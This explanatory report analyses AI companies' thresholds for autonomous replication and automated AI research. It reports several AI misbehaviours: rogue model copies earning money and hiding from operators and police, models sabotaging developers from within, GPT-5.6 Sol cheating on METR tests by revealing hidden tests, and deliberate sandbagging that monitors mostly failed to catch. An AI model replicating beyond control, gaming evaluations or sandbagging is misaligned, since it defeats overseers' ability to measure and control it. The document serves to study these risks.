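Suppose computing costs 1 dollar an hour, as in Segerie's example, and starting a new copy costs 100 dollars. A copy that earns 1.10 dollars an hour saves enough to start another in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. At that rate, one copy would become several hundred in a year. A copy that earns 90 cents an hour would run out of money and stop. A small improvement in earning power could therefore turn a system that always dies out into one that keeps growing.

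The same formula shows how competition could slow the growth. If a rogue copy can do profitable work, so can copies of the same model that a company runs openly. Those copies don't have to hide, and the company can deal normally with banks and cloud providers. As such companies compete, the price of the work should fall towards the cost of the computing. If the surplus fell from 10 cents an hour to 1 cent, the doubling time would rise from six weeks to about 14 months, and the cost of staying hidden could easily use up the remaining cent. Rogue copies that made money from crime would face less of this competition, but their victims and the police would have a reason to look for them.

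Critics of the scenario add that the copies would have to keep up with AI companies that have far more computing power. If the copies fell behind, defenders could use newer models to find them. A population large enough to spend large sums would also have to deceive law enforcement and the businesses it dealt with. A superintelligent system might manage all this. Among systems of roughly human ability, the critics worry more about models that people deploy on purpose, because those could already have access to important institutions and to AI research.

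Segerie's best reply is that the model needs to survive in only one place to spread again. This may well be right, but a hidden copy that can't earn more than it costs does little harm. People might therefore be able to keep the number of copies small even if they couldn't eradicate the model. Selection would also have little effect while the copies were identical, because it needs differences to act on. To create those differences, the copies would have to alter themselves successfully while hiding, with whatever computing power they could afford. The disagreement is mostly about whether they could do this, and neither side has direct evidence.

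People can also supply the parts of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) that an AI system lacks. A company might use AI agents to sell a service, let them rent more servers as demand grows, and train them on the results. The agents would then replicate and adapt in most respects, but under the company's control. Businesses have good commercial reasons to build each of these abilities, so there may be no obvious moment at which ARA arrives. A threshold triggered by copying or earning money alone would catch many ordinary products. ARA is dangerous because the system can keep running while its operators, cloud providers and the police are trying to stop it.

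### A measurement mistaken for a threat

Some people who doubt the scenario also argue that researchers introduced ARA mainly as a benchmark, a concrete measure that roughly tracks other dangers, and that people later mistook it for a threat in itself. If so, objections to Segerie's scenario don't count against the original threshold, which never depended on that scenario.

The documents from the time support this only in part. Anthropic's admission that it had wanted "some threshold" suggests that ARA was more a placeholder than a carefully considered threat. But Kinniment and colleagues called ARA an important example of a dangerous capability and listed ways a large population of copies could cause harm. In the same passage they also used it as a limit on what developers could promise about their models, so the two uses were mixed from the start.

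Each use calls for a different test. A benchmark needs tasks that track general autonomy, and software tasks of two to eight hours do that reasonably well. Time horizon does it better because it is a continuous measure rather than a single pass or fail. But developers train models heavily for programming, so a model could become an excellent engineer while remaining poor at opening accounts, finding paying customers or staying hidden. The benchmark would then make ARA look much closer than it was. The opposite error could occur if a model were good at fraud but mediocre at software.

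A test for the threat would have to measure the obstacles directly. It would check whether the model can earn more than it costs to run, over weeks, while others compete for the same work, whether it can get past identity checks, and whether it recovers when a provider closes its accounts. Such tests are slow, and realistic versions could harm outsiders, which is why the 2023 researchers intercepted their agents' messages and simulated some of the responses. Each precaution makes a test safer but removes some of the difficulty of the real world. Success in a simulation would be a reason to look more closely, but it would be far from proof that the model could survive.

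Direct measures of AI research ability have mostly replaced autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) as an early warning of faster AI progress. Copies of a model on rented machines might improve themselves, but if automated research does speed up progress, it will probably do so inside a company first, because the company's own models already have access to its computers, code and data. An AI research threshold also doesn't depend on skills like opening a bank account, which have little to do with how fast a model can improve its successors.

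ARA is still a useful warning sign of a danger that an AI research threshold can miss. A model might be too weak to speed up a leading company's research but still able to support itself outside anyone's control. The level Anthropic chose in 2023 for lab tests was too far from that danger to justify ASL-3 safeguards automatically, and works better as a checkpoint that leads to more testing. The second stage in Anthropic's sketch, replication in the real world, is a much stronger candidate for a threshold. Developers who publish their models' weights have the most reason to adopt such a threshold, because they can't recall the copies if they discover the ability after release.

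## How do companies define a threshold on automated AI research?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define their AI research threshold in two ways, by ability (a model could do the work of the company's researchers) and by results (AI progress has sped up). Either condition can be met without the other. A model might be able to replace every researcher while progress continues at its old pace, because there aren't enough computers to run more experiments. Or progress might speed up because thousands of copies of a mediocre model have taken over the routine work.

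The table compares the current definitions. Anthropic's comes from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's comes from the Critical level in its April 2025 framework, which the company was still using in August 2026. Google's comes from version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Company | Replacing researchers | Faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | AI capabilities improve at twice the normal pace, plausibly in large part because of automated research |
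| OpenAI (Critical) | A model is a superhuman research scientist | A model cuts the time for a generational improvement to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months |
| Google | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | People have used a model to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |

At Anthropic and OpenAI, either definition is enough. Google treats them as separate levels and recommends stricter security at the level for replacing researchers.

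### Replacing researchers

Anthropic added an AI research threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at Anthropic. The higher level, AI R&D-5, required the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress.

Anthropic has since removed the lower level, AI R&D-4. On 10 February 2026 it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy, and the July version has no level for entry-level work. To reach the threshold now, models must be able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff. This is much more demanding, because senior researchers also decide which questions deserve a large experiment and notice when a result looks wrong, and a model that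 can do everything a new recruit is told to do could still be bad at both.

AI R&D-4's purpose makes the change easier to defend. In May 2025 Anthropic explained that the danger at that level generally came from models sabotaging the company from inside rather than from someone stealing them. The current policy has a separate threshold for sabotage, which depends on how heavily people rely on an AI system, what it has access to, and how capable it is of subterfuge. These factors are better signs of the danger than the ability to do a junior researcher's job. But the AI research threshold no longer has an early level. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards.

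OpenAI has kept an early threshold, called High, which a model reaches when its effect is equivalent to giving every researcher an engineering assistant. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentator calls this threshold "not too high" because models below it aren't frightening in terms of self-improvement.

The next ability on OpenAI's scale is that of a superhuman research scientist, which leaves a wide gap. A system that could do the work of OpenAI's whole staff about as well as they do would fall in that gap. It would meet Anthropic's definition if it were cheap enough. It would also fit OpenAI's general description of Critical, "fully automated AI R&D", though it wouldn't be superhuman. Under OpenAI's more exact definition, it would reach Critical only after speeding up progress fivefold for several months.

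Google's phrase "any team" is ambiguous. It could mean that the model can automate every team, which would put the level close to Anthropic's, or just one team, which would make the level much lower because some teams do more routine work than others. The first reading fits better with Google's expectation that someone with such a model and enough computers could quickly reach far more powerful capabilities.

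Anthropic's and Google's definitions both include cost conditions, so a model that could do all the research at ten times the cost of the staff would not meet either one. This is reasonable if the worry is how quickly the company will automate its own research, because the company would have little reason to use such an expensive model widely, but less so for theft by a government, which might be willing to pay ten times as much.

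### Measuring a faster pace

Anthropic's 2025 definition of dramatic acceleration used effective compute. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute behind the world's most capable model had grown about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024. It got this figure by multiplying three yearly factors:

- 4.2 for the growth in computing power;
- 2.8 for more efficient training;
- 3 for improvements made after the main training, which was an informal estimate.

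Anthropic set the threshold at two years of such progress in one year. Each year's growth multiplies the previous year's, so two years at 35-fold a year give 35², or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

In February 2026 Anthropic changed the wording to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities as a whole improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic specified in version 3.1, released in April, that it meant capabilities as a whole. It called this a clarification with no significant change in substance.

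The two readings differ greatly, as an example from the current policy shows. Suppose that computing power and the efficiency of methods each normally grow threefold a year, so the total grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year. If AI researchers improve only the methods while computing power still grows threefold, the methods have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of normal improvement in one. Researchers who were twice as productive would fall well short of that, especially if they had to wait for computers to run their experiments. A company could therefore see very large gains from AI in its own research without crossing Anthropic's threshold.

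Versions 3.2 and 3.3 did not change the AI research threshold, but version 3.4 revised it again. To meet the threshold, progress must now be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the increase, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

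The last condition excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools bring it back to normal. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, even though AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened without it. The company argues that the trend might continue in such a case. This is true as long as the shortage lasts. If it ended, progress could run at twice the normal pace without any further improvement in the models, and the threshold would have given the company no earlier warning.

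A company can also move a threshold a long way by changing the years it uses as a baseline. By METR's January 2026 estimates, time horizons since 2024 have grown 2.2 times as fast as their average rate since 2019, but only about 1.5 times as fast as their average rate since 2023. These figures can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because time horizon is not the same as AI capabilities as a whole and the figures don't show what caused the change.

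Anthropic says that this threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors at an increasing rate. It also says that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and the repeated revisions support this. They have made the definition more precise but have also added conditions that a company has to judge for itself.

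Google avoids much of this difficulty by giving no number. Progress must be "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and Google can decide later what counts as substantial. OpenAI sets its threshold at producing a generational improvement, such as the step from its model o1 to its model o3, five times as fast as in 2024. It gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. But it doesn't define a generational improvement beyond the one example, so the next step might be larger or smaller than the one from o1 to o3.

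### What the thresholds are supposed to prevent

When Anthropic introduced its threshold in 2024, it worried that AI could advance too quickly and unpredictably for the company to evaluate and address the new risks. It also thought that automated AI research might be an early sign that models could automate research in other fields.

Anthropic's current policy gives more weight to fields other than AI research. The threshold formally covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. Anthropic tests only AI research for now, because AI systems are probably strongest there and it is easier to assess. It adds that AI research alone could cause all the other threats on its list to develop very quickly. Those threats include biological and chemical weapons, so the harms are concrete,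 but they are defined in other thresholds rather than in the one for AI research.

UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic similarly warned investors in a filing that using AI in research could speed up model development beyond the pace at which the company can build and test safety measures.

OpenAI's explanation has an extra step because the danger it associates with the Critical threshold is that its oversight will fall behind new capabilities. People would be harmed only if a dangerous ability appeared, OpenAI missed it or failed to control it, and a person or the model itself used it.

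OpenAI's threshold on AI self-improvement fits only loosely with its own rules. The company sets thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria, one of which is an identifiable causal path to severe harm. It judges rapid self-improvement to be a plausible, new and potentially irreversible risk, but the consequences are so hard to predict that it can describe the beginning of the path much better than the end.

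Google calls AI research ability a risk factor that could contribute to several kinds of severe harm. A thief could use a stolen model to build more powerful ones. A misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, could do more damage. Google also mentions structural risks, which come from AI's wider effects on society. In all these cases, Google says, research ability could reduce society's overall capacity to manage the risks of AI.

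Google puts misalignment and AI research on the same scale, with AI research at the higher levels. At the lowest level, a model understands its situation and can avoid basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. At the AI research levels, misalignment and misuse could become severe. The grouping makes practical sense because a model that does AI research can be dangerous before any customer uses it. Google's safeguards for this group therefore also cover high-risk uses within the company.

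The grouping might lead a company to concentrate on misalignment and judge a well-behaved research model safe. Faster research could be dangerous even if every model follows instructions exactly, for example because the company can't test new abilities as quickly as it creates them. Google's wording does cover this possibility, since it lists misuse and structural risks separately, and its recommended security levels are partly meant to prevent theft.

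### Does OpenAI's Critical level come too late?

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post from May 2026, calculates that three years' worth of progress would occur before the threshold is triggered. It takes "several months" to mean six and assumes that progress jumps to five times its normal pace and stays there. Six months at that pace would produce 30 months of progress, or two and a half years, which the post rounds up to three. Six of those 30 months of progress would have happened anyway, so the extra progress is two years.

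The critic contrasts OpenAI's fivefold speedup with Anthropic's threshold, which requires only a doubling. If Anthropic has to wait for a full year of evidence, the difference is smaller than it looks, because a year at double pace gives 24 months of progress, compared with 30 under OpenAI's definition.

The difference grows if research keeps accelerating, as the critic expects. Suppose the pace of progress starts at its normal level and doubles every six months. The table shows when each company would reach its threshold, how much progress it would have made by then, and how long the next two years' worth would take. The rate is invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on its exact value.

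| Threshold | Time until the crossing | Pace at the crossing | Progress so far, at the normal pace | Time for the next two years' worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, if it notices a doubled pace at once | 6 months | 2 times normal | 9 months | 7.5 months |
| Anthropic, if it waits for a year with two years' progress | 11 months | 3.7 times normal | 23 months | 5 months |
| OpenAI, after six months at five times normal or faster | 20 months | 10 times normal | 6.5 years | 2 months |

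In this example, OpenAI's lagging indicator would be almost useless as a warning. By the time OpenAI met it, the company would have made more than six years' worth of progress, and the next two years' worth would take about two months. Many of the abilities that an AI research threshold is meant to warn of could already exist. A threshold on a bootstrapping step gives early warning only if the company crosses it before the step has produced most of its gains.

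OpenAI also has the leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist. The critic dismisses it because such a model could already do AI research better than the best people. That goes a little too far, since OpenAI would still need time to run many copies and benefit from their work. But the indicator would give warning only of the speed-up, and perhaps not much warning. Many copies of a model less capable than a superhuman scientist could also speed up progress fivefold, which would leave OpenAI with only the lagging indicator to rely on.

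The better defence of OpenAI is that the High level is supposed to be the early warning, rather than Critical. OpenAI's biology and cybersecurity thresholds would also still apply between the two levels. The critic's argument is therefore much stronger against the Critical level than against the whole framework. However, High requires only tighter security for self-improvement.

OpenAI promises to halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that it had not yet specified them. If OpenAI waited until it met the lagging indicator, it would also have to design them while working with models already years ahead of those its staff were used to overseeing.

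Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). A week later it added that this had already happened. Such delays are hard to avoid when a threshold depends on measured progress, because the research behind a new model is finished before anyone can test the model.

Anthropic's definition can avoid the delay, because the company can "observe or expect" a doubling. On 10 November 2026 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. OpenAI could make its indicator trigger earlier in the same way, by including an expected fivefold speed-up. However, a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future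 models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

A law might need an even lower threshold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that legislation include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". OpenAI's Critical level could not serve as such a limit, because a model that reaches it is, by OpenAI's definition, already improving itself recursively.

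### A halt at a two-month time horizon

The forum critic would replace OpenAI's definition with a halt once an independent body measures a two-month time horizon on METR's tests. The critic chose two months as roughly the time a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, would accept.

This limit has advantages over one based on a fivefold speed-up. Nobody has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, or decide what counts as a generation. A company can see the limit approaching and plan for it. A model would also probably reach the limit before becoming a superhuman research scientist, since it would only have to succeed half the time at work a good human researcher can already do.

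The critic estimates that, with horizons doubling about every three and a half months, there are "roughly, hopefully, two years to prepare". This looks too optimistic. At 160 working hours a month, two months is 320 hours. Reaching a 320-hour horizon from 16 hours, the limit of what METR considers reliable, takes 4.3 doublings, or about 15 months. Counting two calendar months around the clock, as 1,440 hours, gives an estimate close to two years. But METR's horizons refer to the time people spend on a task, so the shorter estimate is more appropriate. A rule that required a company to halt would have to specify in advance which hours count.

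A 320-hour horizon would also be very hard to measure, though the critic faults OpenAI's indicators for being unmeasurable. It is 20 times longer than METR's current tasks can reliably support. To measure it directly, METR would need tasks that take skilled people months. Timing one person on each of 30 two-month tasks would alone take five person-years. METR could extrapolate from shorter tasks, but a company facing a halt would have a strong incentive to dispute the result.

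Even with better tasks, the date of the halt would be uncertain. At the critic's doubling time, a confidence interval as wide as METR's for Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to more than seven months of progress. Measurement error might lead a company to halt half a year too early, which would be very expensive, or half a year too late, which could be dangerous.

The number also may not measure the right thing. METR's tasks have clear criteria for success, while a researcher writing a paper first has to find a question worth answering. A model could pass the limit through excellent programming and still have poor judgement about research, in which case the halt would be premature. The halt would come too late if a model had already sped up research considerably, long before reaching the limit, by completing thousands of experiments that each take a person a day.

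The critic admits that two months is "somewhat arbitrary" and cares more about having a concrete commitment in advance. An arbitrary number is easier to accept if crossing it requires a company to test more thoroughly and finish its preparations rather than to stop. A shorter horizon would be a better trigger for that work, because METR could develop the tasks for it sooner and the company would still have time to use what it learned.

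## Can anyone tell whether an AI research threshold has been crossed?

Between November 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic released a series of leading models and concluded that each was below its AI research threshold. On 10 November 2026 it announced that it had met the threshold. It based these decisions more on judgement than on test results, because its models had largely become too capable for the tests to measure.

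### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Anthropic assessed these two models against AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. The company's automated tests were easier than that work, so a model that failed them was clearly below the level, but one that passed had not necessarily reached it.

In November 2025 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.5 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, although the model scored close to the maximum on all of the tests (*Claude Opus 4.5 system card*, 2025). Anthropic also asked staff who used the model heavily how much more productive it made them. The median estimate was a doubling, and the mean was more than a tripling.

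Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. The *Special edition* (2026) of the newsletter The Memo quotes Anthropic's admission that most of the automated tests "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out the level. In one of them, the model had to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic on an AI chip. Anthropic treated a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to about 40 hours of expert work. Whether Opus 4.6 passed that mark depended on its scaffold, the software around the model. It reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, according to the forum post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, but only 190-fold with the standard one, according to notes titled *Claude Opus 4.6*.

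The decision therefore depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five did not choose "unlikely" at first. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

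Staff estimates of the productivity gain from Opus 4.6 ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 and a mean of 152. A gain of 152 per cent means about 2.5 times the output, which is lower than the mean for Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.6 was the stronger model. Different people may have answered each time, and with so few people, one extreme answer can shift the mean a lot. If 16 people gave estimates, the 700 per cent answer alone contributed 44 of the 152 points.

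Anthropic acknowledged on 10 February that ruling out the AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already committed to publishing reports on the risk of sabotage for its strongest models, so that less would depend on those assessments.

### What METR made of the survey

Anthropic gave METR access to the survey questions and some unpublished evidence. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but did not think Anthropic's evidence was enough to show it.

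The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so fifteen people who each put the chance at 40 per cent would have given the same answers as fifteen who put it at zero. A company can't infer a very low risk from those answers. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1 per cent, or letting people give any percentage.

The survey may also have biased people towards low answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, the safety level that a crossing would trigger, and the table with the main question was about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think those conversations put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of them. One of the five never directly answered the question, so METR objected to Anthropic's statement that none of the participants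 believed the model met the threshold.

These problems are easy to fix, but METR's objection to the argument as a whole is harder to answer. Anthropic had reasoned that the danger was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR objected that progress might become much faster before full automation, if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction.

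METR agreed with the conclusion largely because of evidence from elsewhere. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the model had been public for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. This is a sensible way to assess a model already on the market, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to release one. METR published the review on 8 May, three months after Anthropic made its decision.

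Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on system cards, reached a similar view in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He thought Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its process was breaking down and could not be relied on to give the right answer for Opus 5. He also thought every other company's process was worse.

### From Opus 4.8 to the announcement in November

Anthropic cleared some of its later models by comparing them with stronger ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concluded that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, similarly found that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

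This reasoning is sound as long as Anthropic was right about the stronger model. But how much research a company can automate depends on price as well as ability, because the company can run more copies of a cheaper model. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz accepted the comparison on condition that Anthropic had checked whether half the price and a somewhat higher speed changed the answer. He also complained that models had saturated the autonomy tests and that the company was "going on vibes".

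The assessment therefore depended mostly on Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described in June as the most capable model it had trained. Anthropic judged it well below its human engineers at AI research and found that its abilities were on the expected trend. METR's outside testing was consistent with this. The comparison with engineers is reassuring because it suggests the model can't replace staff. The trend is more relevant to whether AI is accelerating research, but an expected trend can include help from AI. If each model slightly speeds up the development of the next, a forecaster who extends the curve will count that help as normal progress.

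In September Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI when it assessed Claude Opus 5.5. Seven weeks later it announced that it had met the threshold. That is far too short a time to observe a new sustained rate of progress, but the two statements are compatible because the second relied partly on a forecast. Anthropic might still have been below the threshold based only on what it had observed in its current models.

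### How OpenAI classed its models

OpenAI has a simpler task at its High level, because it only needs to judge how useful a model is as an engineering assistant. For GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company used five tests, which it had introduced with GPT-5.6 Sol earlier that year. Models were nearing the maximum score on one of the older tests, and another turned out to include problems that were unsolvable under the test conditions.

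OpenAI gives most detail about a test of 41 real bugs from its own research experiments. Experienced researchers had needed hours to days to fix each one. Astra scored 78.05 per cent, equivalent to 32 of the 41. This was meaningfully better than Sol's score but below the score OpenAI uses as an indication of High. The company considers debugging a possible early sign of faster research, because a bug can waste computing power as well as people's time.

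In the other four tests, a model has to:

- write fast kernels for OpenAI's own hardware;
- shorten the training time of a small language model on a single chip;
- improve an existing open model within five hours, also on one chip;
- compete on 72 machine learning problems, mostly of the kind found in public competitions.

Astra did well on the kernels and beat Sol at training the small model. OpenAI fairly cautioned that success there doesn't show that a model could design and carry out a frontier training run. The tests cover much of an engineer's work but very little of the choice of what to work on, so they fit the High level fairly well but would be poor evidence about a superhuman research scientist.

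OpenAI classed Astra, and later the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as below High for self-improvement. The non-profit SecureBio tested Astra on biology, and the security company Irregular tested it on hacking, but OpenAI reported only its own results for self-improvement.

A low score also means little if the model is deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on some tests to see whether its monitors could detect it. On a set of coding tasks, the monitors caught fewer than half of the cases when Astra wasn't told to evade them, and about 2 per cent when it was. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging. Because OpenAI had asked for the behaviour, this isn't evidence that Astra sandbagged on the research tests. But as models improve, companies will find it harder to treat a low score as proof of low ability.

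### An outside measurement that depended on the scoring

METR (2026) ran its time horizon tests on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, and access to the model's raw reasoning. METR found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In some tasks, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

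METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about 18 months of progress. Whether a halt at a two-month horizon (320 working hours) looked imminent or remote would have depended on the method used. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust.

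METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. In other words, it assumed that Sol was roughly as capable as expected, which was very likely right for this model. But an AI research threshold is supposed to detect a break from the trend, and an evaluator who relies on the trend to interpret unclear results will tend to miss such a break.

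### Large inputs, no measured doubling

While Anthropic was finding its models below the threshold, it was also publishing figures on how much of its work they did. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind that estimate.

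OpenAI made a comparable claim three days after it published Astra's classification. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Such an intern is less capable than the mid-career engineer described in the High level, so OpenAI's two statements are compatible, but only narrowly.

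It may seem odd that AI could write most of a company's code without doubling its progress. A small model shows how this can happen. Let L be the amount of research labour, human and AI together, and C the computing power available for experiments. Measure both relative to their normal level, and suppose that

pace of progress = L^α × C^(1 − α)

The exponent α says how much labour matters compared with computing power. If it is one half, the pace grows with the square root of research labour. With the same computers, a company then needs four times the labour to double its progress. The value of one half is only an illustration, and the answer is sensitive to it:

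| Exponent α | Pace if labour doubles | Labour needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.23 times normal | 10 times normal |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times normal | 4 times normal |
| 0.8 | 1.74 times normal | 2.4 times normal |

The shares that companies report also translate into less extra labour than one might think. Suppose AI takes over a fraction s of the research work, and people spend the time they save on the rest, which AI can't do. If the team needs both kinds of work in the same proportions as before, its effective labour rises by at most a factor of 1/(1 − s). If s is 26 per cent, that is 1.35 times the labour and, with an exponent of one half, 1.16 times the progress. Writing code is only part of research. If it took a third of people's time, automating 80 per cent of it would raise the pace of progress to at most 1.17 times normal. To get four times the labour, AI would have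 to take over 75 per cent of all the work.

The model could underestimate how much AI speeds up research. AI systems might run experiments that nobody would have bothered with, so the proportions needn't stay fixed. They might also waste less computing power. If a quarter of all computing power went to faulty experiments and AI prevented this, useful computing power would rise by a third, and the pace of research by 15 per cent with no extra labour. But somebody has to check what the AI produces, which reduces the time saved.

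Computing power also makes it hard to say what caused an increase. With an exponent of one half on each input, a company that doubles both its research labour and its computers doubles its progress. Each input contributes a factor of 1.41, so AI would account for at most half of the speed-up. Anthropic would then have to decide whether that counts as "in large part".

So the high shares don't show either that Anthropic was wrong to report no doubling in September or that a doubling was far off. In this model, raising the share from 26 to 50 per cent increases the pace from 1.16 to 1.41 times normal, and raising it to 75 per cent brings the pace to twice normal. The last part of the work has the largest effect, so a company that watched only the pace of progress would see little change for a long time and then a great deal in a few months. This is a good reason to track the share as well.

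### Independent evidence on research automation

Measuring how much AI speeds people up has become harder as the tools have improved. METR used to run randomised trials in which developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described this method as unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or left out certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work, so the measured speedup was probably too low. Many developers now also run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on any one task no longer measures their output well.

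METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these gains. If they are accurate and the exponent is one half, they would raise the pace of progress by 18 to 41 per cent, well below a doubling.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers turned out similarly. Two cases are very few, and the people who knew the questions best had to judge the results, which would be hard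 to repeat for every new model.

The study is good evidence that these models could not replace a company's researchers, but it is less clear what it shows about acceleration. The forum post *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that automating a whole project is a hard way to speed up research, and that companies are probably using AI in easier ways. "Nothing" is too strong, because the work that AI can't do limits how much faster a team can go. But if engineering made up three quarters of the work, agents like those in the study could quadruple a team's labour and double its progress, even if every project they ran alone was rejected.

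Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability tests may not reflect how much research companies automate in practice. In a newsletter post of the same name, they add that even the tests behind METR's time horizon, which METR designed to last, can saturate quickly. The paper proposes metrics for the extent of automation, its effects on AI progress and oversight, and whether it speeds up capabilities more than safety work. A company would have to collect much of the data for these metrics itself, since outsiders can't see how its staff divide their time or what it spends on experiments.

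### Twice as fast as what?

Even with perfect records, a company would struggle to choose a baseline rate of progress, because the pace changed before AI systems did much research. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, examined four measures of capability. Three showed strong evidence of a speed-up compared with a straight trend since 2023. The best fit had separate trends for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several other curves also fitted each measure well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate.

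By this estimate, the pace of progress had already doubled compared with the trend for ordinary models, probably because of a new training method. A company that uses the older trend as its baseline has therefore passed the doubling regardless of what its AI research systems contribute, while one that uses the newer trend has to reach four to six times the older pace.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy partly addresses this by comparing progress with the fastest pace the company has seen without significant help from AI. But its employees were already reporting in late 2025 that their productivity had doubled. Suppose AI had raised the pace of the baseline generation to 1.3 times the unaided pace, and Anthropic considered this insignificant. Progress would then have to reach 2.6 times the unaided pace to count as a doubling, so the company would recognise one later. Anthropic could correct for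 this only by estimating how fast its researchers would have worked without AI, and they have less and less recent experience of working that way.

### Companies that certify themselves

In every case so far, the company that would bear the burden of a crossing has also chosen the tests, collected the evidence and decided whether the threshold was crossed. The Opus 4.6 survey illustrates how a leading question and a few selective follow-ups can push the result toward the answer the company would prefer, even if everyone acts in good faith.

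Outsiders have mostly agreed with the companies. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion on Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's position on Sol. Anthropic also let METR publish a review that called its evidence inadequate, and then announced in November that it had met its own threshold, which I wouldn't expect from a company determined to avoid declaring a crossing. I think this is reasonable evidence of good faith, but rather weak evidence that the process works. METR's agreement relied on trends and on evidence from after the release, and METR has never had to contradict a company that wanted to launch a model quickly.

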